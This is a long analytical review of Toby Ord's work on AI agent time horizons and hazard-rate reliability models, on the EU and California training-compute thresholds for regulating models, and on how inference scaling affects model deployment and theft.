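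Its successor, Opus 4.6, reached about 12 hours within weeks. Cotra had forecast in January that the record would be 24 hours at the end of the year, but by early March thought this much too low (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). The measurement was also becoming very uncertain, because Opus 4.6 could do nearly every task in the set. The 95% interval for its result ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest. By May it was warning that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable.

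METR published results from a harder set of tasks on 20 November, in a post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months, which is roughly tenfold growth a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January figures, had already put growth at tenfold and predicted that it would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once RL accounted for a sizable fraction of compute spending. Ord's argument about RL also suggests a slowdown, but it had not happened by November 2026.

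The growth rate is much more certain than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with uncertain human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The choice of tasks matters about as much. *How to game the METR plot* suggests that Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed every task that takes two to four hours because METR had only six tasks of that length, most of them from cybersecurity contests.

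### Ord's half-life

Ord wanted to know how an agent could manage an eight-hour task but not a 16-hour one, since a 16-hour task looks like two eight-hour tasks in a row. His explanation uses the hazard rate, the chance of failing in the next moment given no failure so far. If that rate stays constant, the chance of success falls exponentially with task length, as a radioactive substance decays over time. The agent's half-life is then its 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

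A chain of subtasks would produce this pattern. Suppose a job has *N* equal steps, the agent gets each one right with probability *q*, and a single failure ruins the job. The chance of finishing is then *q* multiplied by itself *N* times. An agent that is right 99.3% of the time has about a 50% chance of getting through 100 steps. Because longer jobs have proportionally more steps, success falls exponentially with length:

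$$S(t) = 0.5^{\,t/T_{50}}$$

Doubling a task's length squares the success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Dividing an hour's work into six steps or sixty gives the same success rate, because only the total length enters the formula.

Solving for the length at which the agent succeeds with probability *p* gives

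$$T_p = T_{50}\,\frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}$$

The 80% horizon is therefore about a third as long as the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon a seventh, the 99% horizon a seventieth and the 99.9% horizon a seven-hundredth. Halving the hazard rate doubles every horizon, which would explain why METR's 50% and 80% horizons grow at the same pace.

Ord thought that if agents failed at a constant hazard rate, they were probably not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. People seemed to be better at it. They succeeded at about half of tasks lasting an hour and a half, so at a constant hazard rate they would have succeeded at only 6% of 12-hour tasks. Their actual rate was above 20%.

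The inference about recovery is weaker than the rest of the model, because an agent that caught nine out of ten of its mistakes would also have a constant hazard rate, just a tenth as high. Direct evidence suggests that recovery was already improving. Kwa and colleagues read transcripts of failed runs and found that a 2023 version of GPT-4 had kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of its 31 failures, compared with two of 32 for o1. Half of o1's failures came from giving up too early, on harder tasks than the ones GPT-4 had failed.

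Tests of execution alone had similar results. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers gave models the knowledge and the plan for a long task, leaving them only to carry it out. In models that didn't reason at length, earlier errors made later errors more likely. That would make the hazard rate rise during a task, which is worse than Ord assumed. Qwen3 stayed relatively stable up to the hundredth turn when it reasoned before answering. Prompting a model to reconsider can remove errors, but *The Ineliminable Anchor* warns that it can also make the model abandon a correct answer.

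### Why Ord gave up the constant rate

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with the Weibull distribution, a standard tool for studying survival times, which has one more parameter than Ord's curve:

$$S(t) = 0.5^{\,(t/T_{50})^{k}}$$

When *k* is 1, this is Ord's original law. The hazard rate falls as the task goes on if *k* is below 1 and rises if *k* is above 1, as it does for a machine that wears out. Hamilton found *k* below 1 for every agent. Ord summarises the agents' values as about 0.6, although Hamilton gives a range of 0.6 to 0.9 for the leading ones. For people, *k* was about 0.37. Each time the elapsed time doubles, the hazard rate falls by about a quarter if *k* is 0.6 and by about a third if *k* is 0.37.

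A curve with an extra parameter nearly always fits better, so Ord did not treat the better fit alone as decisive. He changed his mind because *k* was significantly below 1 for every model. METR's first results had also suggested a *k* below 1. A constant hazard rate would make the 80% horizon 3.1 times shorter than the 50% horizon, but Kwa and colleagues found it was four to six times shorter. In a Weibull curve, that gap corresponds to a *k* between about 0.63 and 0.82.

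The table applies the correction to an agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours. The last column shows the same agent with a human *k*.

| | Constant hazard (*k* = 1) | *k* = 0.6 | *k* = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on a 1-hour task | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Success on a 20-hour task | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Success on a 40-hour task | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 80% horizon | 3.2 hours | 1.5 hours | 28 minutes |
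| 99% horizon | 9 minutes | 31 seconds | 0.4 seconds |

On this account, an agent that has not failed by halfway through a 20-hour job has a 70% chance of finishing it, compared with 50% under a constant hazard rate. But the same curve means it fails far more often on short tasks, so a lower *k* isn't better in every way. Newer models have had a lower hazard rate at every stage of a task, but *k* has hardly changed, so their pattern of failure has not become more like a person's.

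The bottom row should not be taken literally. People had a 50% horizon of about an hour and a half in METR's data, so a *k* of 0.37 would put their 99% horizon at about a twentieth of a second, which is too short for any task. In a March note on its statistical methods, METR (2026) mentions research suggesting that people fail at trivial tasks in 0.5% to 1% of attempts, which would fit a 99% horizon of a few seconds.

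METR's log-logistic curve fits slightly better than the Weibull, and Ord reports that it gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. For the 10-hour agent, that would be about 10 minutes, close to the constant-hazard figure he had abandoned. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, and he concludes that the 99% horizon is deeply uncertain.

The factor of 20 depends on how the curves fit the easiest tasks. If both curves passed through the same 50% and 80% horizons, with the 80% horizon a fifth as long as the 50% one, their 99% horizons would differ only about twofold, at three minutes and a minute and a half for the 10-hour agent. METR's March note shows how much easy tasks can distort a fit. Replacing Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes almost doubled its 80% horizon, to over two hours, but reduced its 50% horizon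 from 12 hours to 9. The 50% horizon fell despite the better record because the curve no longer had to flatten out to allow for odd failures on easy tasks. This may partly explain why Opus 4.5 had an excellent 50% horizon but only an average 80% horizon, which had puzzled Ord.

The note also compared the curves on tasks left out of the fitting. The Weibull and most versions of the log-logistic did about equally well, so METR's data isn't enough to determine which one describes the extremes.

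### Long tasks or hard tasks

Ord and Hamilton both describe failure as happening at some moment during a task. METR's horizon data record whether an agent passed or failed tasks of different lengths, but not when it failed. The claim that hazard falls "as the task goes on" therefore comes from comparing different tasks rather than from watching agents work through one.

Ord pointed out in May 2025 that a mixture of easy and hard tasks could make a constant hazard rate look like a falling one. Suppose an agent has a half-life of two hours on half the tasks in a set and 50 hours on the other half. It would succeed on 45% of the 10-hour tasks. If its hazard rate were the same for all tasks, it would succeed on 20% of the 20-hour tasks, the square of 45%. It would actually succeed on 38%, because nearly all its successes at either length come from the easier half. The hazard rate would therefore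 seem to fall, even though it is constant within each task. The human figures have the same weakness, since they combine people of different abilities.

Repeated runs suggest that the mixture matters a great deal. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had been a coin toss, six runs would have had the same result on only about 3% of the tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found the same pattern across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. All of a system's runs at a task had the same result in 83% of cases, while a model based on task length and independent runs predicted about 60%.

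They also estimated how hard each task was for AI, and found that difficulty barely rose with length among tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes. Under a constant hazard rate, an agent that succeeded on 90% of two-minute tasks would succeed on 21% of 30-minute tasks. With a *k* of 0.6, its success rate would still fall to 59%. Within that range, a task's length is therefore little help in predicting whether an agent can do it. Outside it, difficulty rose fairly steadily with length, so the time horizon remains a useful summary for METR's tasks as a whole.

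This weakens the case that agents fail by accumulating random slips. An agent that fails the same task six times out of six probably lacks a skill or knowledge the task requires. Trying again won't help, but a better model might do the task every time. Ord's mechanism is more plausible for the one-third of tasks on which GPT-5's results varied from run to run.

### Work that software can't mark

METR's original tasks have clear instructions and results that software can check, and RL also works best under these conditions. Most jobs are less tidy. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as a changing environment or a limited resource, and found that agents did worse on messier tasks at a given length. However, performance improved at a similar pace on more and less messy tasks, with no sign of a plateau on the messier ones.

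The human times come from people who were new to the project. On a small set of repairs to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers, and the agents' results matched the contractors' times. At those ratios, a task that takes a newcomer 10 hours would take a maintainer between half an hour and two hours.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared METR-style time horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on how well agents do research tasks inside the companies. At 80% success, the METR-style estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam inferred those estimates from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so an error in the conversion would change the ratios. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from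 Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

METR has started to measure this kind of work too. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the November update included an exercise in which models designed new evaluations of AI. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

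### How long until agents are dependable

In 2025 Ord calculated how long agents would take to become more reliable, assuming a constant hazard rate, a curve whose shape stays fixed, and horizons that all double every seven months. For tasks of any given length, agents would reach 80% success about one year after they reached 50%, 99% about four years after, and 99.9% about six years after. Hamilton's correction lengthens those waits, and the faster growth of 2026 shortens them.

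| Success required | *k* = 1, doubling every 7 months | *k* = 0.6, doubling every 7 months | *k* = 1, doubling every 3.6 months | *k* = 0.6, doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11 months | 19 months | 6 months | 10 months |
| 90% | 19 months | 32 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 99% | 3.6 years | 5.9 years | 1.8 years | 3.1 years |
| 99.9% | 5.5 years | 9.2 years | 2.8 years | 4.7 years |

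With a *k* of 0.6 and the recent doubling time, the wait for 99% reliability is a little shorter than Ord first calculated, because the two changes nearly cancel out. If the best agents completed tasks a working week long half the time in November 2026, they would complete them 99% of the time between autumn 2028 and the end of 2029. These dates apply to tasks like METR's. If horizons on ordinary office work are 33 times shorter but grow as fast, they are five doublings behind, which adds a year and a half. Naam argues that they are growing more slowly, which would make the delay keep increasing.

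These dates assume that the 99% horizon will grow at the same rate as the 50% horizon. METR expects this because the 50% and 80% horizons have risen together. It hasn't measured the 99% horizon. Doing so would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and the result would depend heavily on whether a few were faulty.

For a business, an agent's average success rate over many kinds of task may matter less than its success rate on the task the business needs done. If most tasks are ones an agent nearly always passes or nearly always fails, a company can find some that are safe to hand over long before the average success rate reaches 99%. But showing that a task is safe to hand over takes many trials. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time will pass six tests in a row more often than not, and it takes about 300 successes without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the true rate is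 at least 99%. A company that processes thousands of similar invoices can run that many tests in a day, but one that wants an agent to spend a week on a new product can't, so it will have to check the work.

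## Whether laws can still sort models by training compute

Lawmakers have to decide which models need testing, preferably before developers finish building them. Since 2023 they have mostly relied on training-compute thresholds. Ord argues that a model below such a threshold can perform like one above it if it gets enough inference compute. Critics got another reason to doubt the thresholds in December 2026, when Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year had stayed under California's threshold.

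### Where the thresholds stand

The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, which was still in the official text in July 2026 (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*). The law presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses a systemic risk. Its developer must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure it against attackers. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) also tell developers to notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold, or of learning that a model will pass it. On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to fine developers who break these rules. According to Andrš's *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (2026), the Act may also cover models that a company never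 releases.

California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute. According to AGORA's archived copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a model above that threshold. If the developer's annual revenue exceeds $500 million, it must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summarise its risk assessments for each such model. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, uses the same threshold, as did President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. That order is no longer in force, and Congress has not passed a law to replace it.

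By Ord's figures, GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so the European threshold of 10²⁵ is half of that and the Californian threshold of 10²⁶ is five times as much. In its worked examples, the Commission assumes that an H100, a common AI chip, can perform 989 trillion operations a second and runs at half that rate in practice. On those assumptions, a developer would need to run about 2,300 H100s for 100 days to reach the European threshold and about 23,000 to reach the Californian one.

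The Commission calls training compute an imperfect proxy for what a model can do. It chose the measure because one number reflects both the model's size and the amount of training data, and because developers can estimate it fairly easily. Since developers have to reserve chips in advance, they can make this estimate before training starts, when the model's abilities can't yet be tested.

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended thresholds on similar grounds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They argued that compute correlates with capability and risk, that developers can measure it early and that outsiders can verify it. But they wanted regulators to use compute only as a first filter. A model above the threshold would be examined more closely, and the results would determine what precautions it needed.

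Sara Hooker took the opposite view the same year, in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, so fixed thresholds would probably fail to reduce risk. No model in public use had reached the 10²⁶ threshold in Biden's order at the time, so the threshold was a guess about where danger would begin.

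The EU's rule works much as Heim and Koessler recommended, because a developer can contest the presumption. To do so, it must prove that its model does not match the most advanced ones. The Commission will not accept the argument that safety measures have made a powerful model harmless. It also expects the standard for "most advanced" to rise over time, so a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP could be exempt once much better ones are common. SB 53 has no procedure for contesting a model's classification.

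### What the laws count as training

The industry's turn to reinforcement learning would have weakened these laws badly if they counted only pretraining. The table compares the two legal texts.

| Use of compute | EU AI Act | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Counts | Counts |
| RL and fine-tuning | Counts | Counts |
| Generating private synthetic data | Counts, including discarded samples | Not mentioned |
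| Generating synthetic data that anyone can access | Does not count | Not mentioned |
| Training the "parent" model used in distillation | Does not count | Not mentioned |
| Experiments that teach researchers better methods | Does not count | Not mentioned |
| Answering users after release | Does not count | Not mentioned |

SB 53 explicitly counts RL as training compute. The Commission also includes it, because it counts all compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. If a developer spends 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP on pretraining and about as much again on RL, as xAI apparently did with Grok 4, the total is 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the model crosses the European threshold because of its RL.

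Synthetic data can matter just as much. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, lists generating such data among the activities that count toward training compute. In the Commission's example, a developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100. Generating a token takes about a third as much compute as training on one, so if the same model does both, generating the 100 samples takes more than three times as much compute as training on the chosen 10. A lab that relies heavily on this method could have a much higher total under EU law than under California's if California does not treat data generation as part of the "original training run".

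The European exception for distillation could matter more as labs train models on one another's outputs. A developer might spend 10²⁶ FLOP on a large model and use it to teach a new, smaller one. The smaller model's total includes the private data that the larger one wrote for it, but not the 10²⁶ FLOP behind the teacher. If the developer instead starts from the larger model's parameters and trains them further, the earlier compute counts. Two models of similar ability could then fall on different sides of the line because their developers built them in different ways. (The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.)

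### How inference can lift a model over the line

Neither law counts the compute a model uses once it is serving customers, and Ord's challenge concerns this part. In his February 2025 essay, Ord proposes a rule of thumb for comparing models that have different amounts of each kind of compute:

$$\text{effective OOMs} = \text{OOMs of pretraining} + 0.7 \times \text{OOMs of inference}$$

OOM stands for order of magnitude. Under this rule, ten times as much inference is worth about five times as much pretraining. Ord takes a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the European threshold, and gives it 10,000 times as much inference compute. Its effective total is 24 + 0.7 × 4, or 26.8 orders of magnitude. He rounds this up and says the model might perform like one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP. By the same formula, the model would need about 27 times as much inference to match one trained at the European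 threshold, and about 720 times as much to match one trained at the Californian threshold.

The 0.7 is a compromise, since Ord cites research in which a tenfold increase in inference often matched an increase in pretraining of between half an order of magnitude and a full one. Over four orders of magnitude of inference, that range means the model in his example could end up anywhere from 10²⁶ to 10²⁸. The returns also vary by task, and are highest where someone can check the answer or where people also need a long time to think.

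Ord expects the first problems to come from people who multiply inference compute by a very large factor, such as 100,000, on a few important tasks. A rough calculation shows why this could be practical. Under the usual recipe of about 20 training tokens per parameter, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would have about 90 billion parameters and 1.8 trillion tokens of training data. Generating a token takes a third as much compute as training on one, so the training run would use as much compute as generating about 5.5 trillion tokens. If an answer normally takes 1,000 tokens and the user multiplies that by 10,000, it would take about 550,000 answers to match the training compute. Using that multiple for every answer would be ruinously expensive for a public chatbot, but someone who needed only 100 answers would use about 0.02% of the training compute.

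However, a model can't always make good use of so much inference. Ord grants that many techniques stop benefiting from more compute at some point, and that getting past this plateau takes substantial research. A GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times its usual compute might waste most of that compute. As a counterexample, he cites o3, which used 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, OpenAI's smallest reasoning model, without levelling off. He also suspects that OpenAI's deep research, an agent based on o3, performs better than a system pretrained with 10²⁶ FLOP would, although it may technically be below that threshold.

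These examples show that OpenAI can delay the plateau, but they are weaker evidence about the kind of model a regulator would miss, a small one trained with 10²⁴ FLOP by someone with less expertise. The Navier–Stokes proof doesn't provide that evidence either, because OpenAI's agents ran on one of the company's best internal models. *Large Language Monkeys* is closer to Ord's scenario. In it, repeated attempts let a weaker programming model beat the best single-attempt score, but only with software to pick out the successful attempts. A person trying to make a weapon would have no such software for most of the steps.

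### From "breaking" to "complicating"

In February 2025 Ord discussed this under a heading about "breaking" the strategy of governance by compute thresholds. In his October report for GovAI he uses the same example of the 10²⁴ model, but writes only that inference scaling "complicates" the use of thresholds and does not necessarily mean that governments should abandon them.

Ord had already described the plateaus in February, so they don't explain the change. In October he added the argument that models trained with a lot of compute can also use extra inference, and that the most capable models will probably still be among them. If a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP both get 10,000 times as much inference, the formula adds 2.8 orders of magnitude to each, and the larger model keeps its lead. A training-compute threshold therefore still identifies the most capable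 models when inference budgets are similar.

This is a good defence of thresholds as a way to find the frontier, but it is less convincing if the aim is to find every model that could do serious harm. A small model that can help someone design a pathogen after a week of reasoning is dangerous even if a larger one could do it in an hour. California's legislators acknowledged in the findings at the start of SB 53 that models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require additional legislation.

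Ord had also explained in February why lawmakers can't just add inference compute to the training total. He wrote that the existing approach regulates dangerous objects, while a threshold that included inference would depend on how someone used them. The developer of an open-weight model, for example, doesn't know how long each user will run it. A regulator would have to apply the limit to users or to the companies that rent them chips.

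### The larger problem of efficient training

Better training methods make training-compute thresholds less effective even if nobody increases inference. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) quotes his remark that many used "considerably less" and reports a later clarification on Twitter that the figure includes RL.

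The word "most" allows for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, who replied to the post, thinks Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, and probably Opus 5.5, could have used more than 10²⁶ operations without contradicting the statement. He guesses that several other Opus models used less. If Nesov is right, Anthropic's best models may still be above California's threshold.

Any Claude model trained with less than 10²⁶ operations is not a "frontier model" under SB 53, however well it performs, unless California also counts the compute used to generate synthetic data and this brings the total above the threshold. Anthropic could release a model that stayed below the threshold without the transparency report that the law requires for frontier models. The European threshold of 10²⁵ leaves much more room for efficiency gains before leading models fall below it.

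Kaplan's disclosure also weakens Ord's October argument that the most capable models will be those with the most compute. Ord writes in the same report that Grok 4 used about 10²⁶ FLOP for post-training alone and did not seem to improve much as a result. In 2026 Anthropic advanced the frontier with models that used less than that for their entire training. Training compute is a poor way to rank models when one company can get far more capability from each FLOP than another.

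Ord's formula lets us compare the two threats. The table uses an Epoch AI estimate, which Ord relied on in *The Scaling Paradox*, that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by two-thirds each year. The last column shows how much extra inference would have the same effect as the better training methods.

| Years after a model is trained with 10²⁶ FLOP | Training compute needed to match it | Equivalent increase in inference |
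|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 5-fold |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 23-fold |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 110-fold |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 530-fold |

After a little over two years, a developer could match the original model without reaching even the European threshold. A 10,000-fold increase in inference still equals more than four years of these gains, so Ord's scenario is more serious for a few expensive tasks. For ordinary use, efficient training probably weakens the thresholds more, because the developer pays for it once and every user benefits, without anyone having to get past a plateau. There is also direct evidence that it has already put leading models below a legal threshold.

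backslashN draws a further consequence for international agreements. Some proposals would let researchers publish better algorithms openly, on the theory that inspectors could monitor every computing cluster large enough to use them dangerously. If frontier models need less than 10²⁶ FLOP, many more clusters are large enough. At the Commission's assumed speed, 2,300 H100s could complete a 10²⁶ run in under three years, and a threefold gain in efficiency would bring an equally good model within reach in about 11 months.

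Under Recital 111, the Commission should adjust the threshold for "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for dangerous abilities, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But there is also a reason to raise it, because more companies can afford 10²⁵ FLOP as chips improve, and a fixed threshold then covers more models that are far from the frontier.

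The European debate has mainly concerned the second problem. *AI Act Documents*, on a website about the law, cites estimates that hundreds of models will pass 10²⁵ within a few years. It urges the Commission to update the threshold and give developers a quick way to contest the presumption. MLex's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* reported that the Commission would brief governments on an update in September 2025. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for that year. But in April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to a change, although experts and EU governments had asked for one and tens of models were about to pass the threshold.

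If the Commission raised the threshold to 10²⁶, it would have fewer models to supervise. It would also lose the automatic presumption for many of the Claude models that Kaplan describes.

### Other ways to choose which models to regulate

Ord's simplest fix keeps the main threshold and adds a lower one, at perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP, for models post-trained to benefit from long reasoning. He admits this would make the rules more complicated and the boundary less clear. The lower threshold would also cover far more developers. Under the Commission's guidelines, training compute is approximately six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, so a model with 10 billion parameters and 17 trillion training tokens reaches 10²⁴ FLOP. Since reasoning training has become routine, the lower threshold would in practice become the main one.

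According to the California Assembly's analysis of SB 53, legislators excluded models below the compute threshold to meet opponents' concerns. They also removed the Attorney General's power to adjust which developers the law covers. Instead, the state's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and the legislature decides whether to adopt them. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law applies to them, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can verify it. Those criteria favour another compute threshold, whatever its weaknesses.

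Capability tests would account for both efficient training and long reasoning, since they directly measure what a model can do. Ord recommends that regulators run them with large inference budgets to see what a determined user could get from the model. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, on the website of the Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes one approach that combines scores on several benchmarks into a single measure. The suggested benchmarks include GPQA Diamond and the hardest part of MATH. Principal components analysis, a statistical method, sets each benchmark's weight based on how models' scores vary together.

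Fixed score thresholds go out of date, just as fixed compute thresholds do. A score of 75% on GPQA Diamond no longer identifies a frontier model, because even a very cheap model can reach it. The result also depends on how the tester sets up the model. If the legal threshold were 80% on ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra would have fallen below it in one of ARC Prize's two set-ups and above it in the other. A regulator would have to specify the software and the budget as well as the score, and keep revising all three.

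Pretraining loss is a measure somewhere between training compute and capability tests. Pachocki proposed that labs commit not to go below agreed levels of loss until they had reached milestones in understanding and monitoring their models. A developer that trains more efficiently gets a lower loss with the same compute, so loss would reflect progress that a count of FLOP doesn't capture. But pretraining loss leaves out the gains from RL, so a developer would have to combine a loss limit with some test of the finished model.

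Article 51 also lets the European Commission designate an individual model as a systemic risk even if it used less than 10²⁵ FLOP, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The Commission can consider the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can access, which all affect how much harm a model could do with a large inference budget. This power suits Ord's case of an unusually powerful small model, but only if someone notices the model. The Commission gave low priority to the detailed criteria for designation in an internal document, according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*. SB 53 contains no similar power, and Ord notes that California could not switch to capability-based thresholds under the law as it stands.

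The EU has partly solved the problem of inference for models that already count as systemic risks. Ord reports that the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which sets out how developers can meet their obligations, requires them to account for inference compute when they assess a model. This makes the assessment more realistic but does not help find models below the threshold. The code also has less legal force than an official "harmonised standard". Developers who follow such a standard are legally presumed to have complied, and the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) notes that the code does not provide this presumption. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested harmonised standards for general-purpose models.

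A more radical fix is to regulate companies instead of models. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), and Ord thinks concerns about transparency may strengthen their case. This approach also suits the problem of efficient training. Labs use much of their compute on experiments that lead to better methods, and the European guidelines exclude these experiments from a model's compute total. A rule based on a company's overall spending would include them.

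In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) suggest how a company-level rule might work. AI companies would regularly disclose how they divide their compute, and an independent auditor would check the figures. In one illustration, a company uses 64% of its compute for research on new capabilities and 19% to serve customers. Governments could then cap the research share. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. The auditor would need far more access than checking a single training run requires, and companies would have an incentive to label research as something else.

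SB 53 already considers a company's size, but only after the company has trained or started to train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. A developer with $50 billion in revenue and excellent models trained with just under that much compute has no duties under the law. California could fix this by covering any company with high enough revenue or research spending, regardless of training compute. This change would not help with a small group that downloads an open-weight model and runs it for 10,000 times as long as usual, because the group has no large revenue, research budget or training run for a regulator to find.

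## Who gets powerful AI, and how widely it spreads

Much of Ord's thinking about governance starts from the fact that a group running a downloaded model for 10,000 times as long as usual has to pay for all that computation itself. Anyone with a copy of a model's parameters has the abilities it gained in training. If an ability depends on inference-at-deployment, they also need chips and electricity for every answer, so being able to run the model matters more than having a copy of it.

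Ord expects inference scaling to affect how many copies of a new model can work at once, what a thief gains by stealing the model, who gets the best answers, and how much power governments have over the industry. He works out these effects for a scenario in which pretraining is stuck at about the level of GPT-5 and nearly all further progress comes from longer reasoning. That scenario has only partly come true, because pretraining improved quickly in 2026.

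### How many copies can run at once

Training a frontier model takes a vast number of chips, which the company can use to run the model as soon as training ends. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has estimated that they could run millions of copies. Ord points out that if the model reaches its level of ability by using 100 times as much inference, the same chips can run only 1% as many copies. A company that could run 5 million copies of a purely pretrained model could run 50,000 of the reasoning model. It could instead run all 5 million, with each taking 100 times as long over a task, and get the same amount of work done per day.

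The starting number of AI workers is very uncertain. In October 2025, Epoch AI calculated that a company like OpenAI had the hardware for about 7 million "digital workers" on the tasks AI could already do, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) uses forecast shipments of memory chips, which limit production, to estimate how much AI hardware the whole industry could build from 2025 through 2027. Running today's best models without a break, this hardware could supply as many working hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper Chinese model, it could run about 1.9 billion agents, which would work as many hours as 8 billion employees.

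Using the best models therefore reduces the hours of work available by a factor of 11 to 57. This is the kind of trade-off Ord describes, although some of the difference probably comes from the size of the models rather than the length of their reasoning. Li and Bye also count each continuously running session as one agent, even if it takes 100 times as long over each task, so their totals would not show the drop in completed tasks that worries Ord.

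The supply of hardware is growing fast enough to offset much of that loss. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. One likely reason for the difference is that a chip generating text spends much of its time waiting for data from memory, and newer chips move data faster. If the capacity to run agents kept growing 4.6-fold a year, it would make up for a hundredfold increase in inference in about three years.

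Demand for tokens may be growing even faster than supply. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that supply grows 3.4-fold a year for a fixed model and demand roughly tenfold, though its evidence on demand is indirect. Agents also use more capacity per token, because they often have to keep a long history of their work in context. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of Nvidia's Blackwell chips at the end of 2025 could write 20 billion tokens a second if each request came with 8,000 tokens of input, but only 500 million with 128,000. Longer inputs can therefore cut the number of copies of an agent that the same chips can run by a factor of 40, even if each copy writes no more than before.

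### What a stolen or downloaded model is worth

In February 2025 Ord reasoned that if training had reached a plateau, a thief who stole a frontier model would save only the cost of training something like GPT-4. That cost was falling about fourfold a year. If it started at $100 million, a theft a year later would save $25 million, and a theft the year after that would save about $6 million. A thief who wanted to offer the model to the public would still have to pay for all the inference. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Ord for 80,000 Hours, gave the example of an industry that does 1% of its computation in training and 99% in use, where getting the model for free would save 1% of the total.

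When Meta published an open-weight model, it had already paid for most of the computation its users would benefit from. Ord told Wiblin that releasing a reasoning model is more like "bring your own compute". He therefore expected open-weight models to become less valuable to honest users and less dangerous if misused.

Developers' budgets have stayed far from Wiblin's example, since OpenAI and Anthropic both put a large share of their compute into research and training in 2025. Someone who stole a model from either company would pay for none of that research and training. Better pretraining in 2026 also made the parameters more valuable, because it gave models abilities that don't depend on how long the thief can afford to run them.

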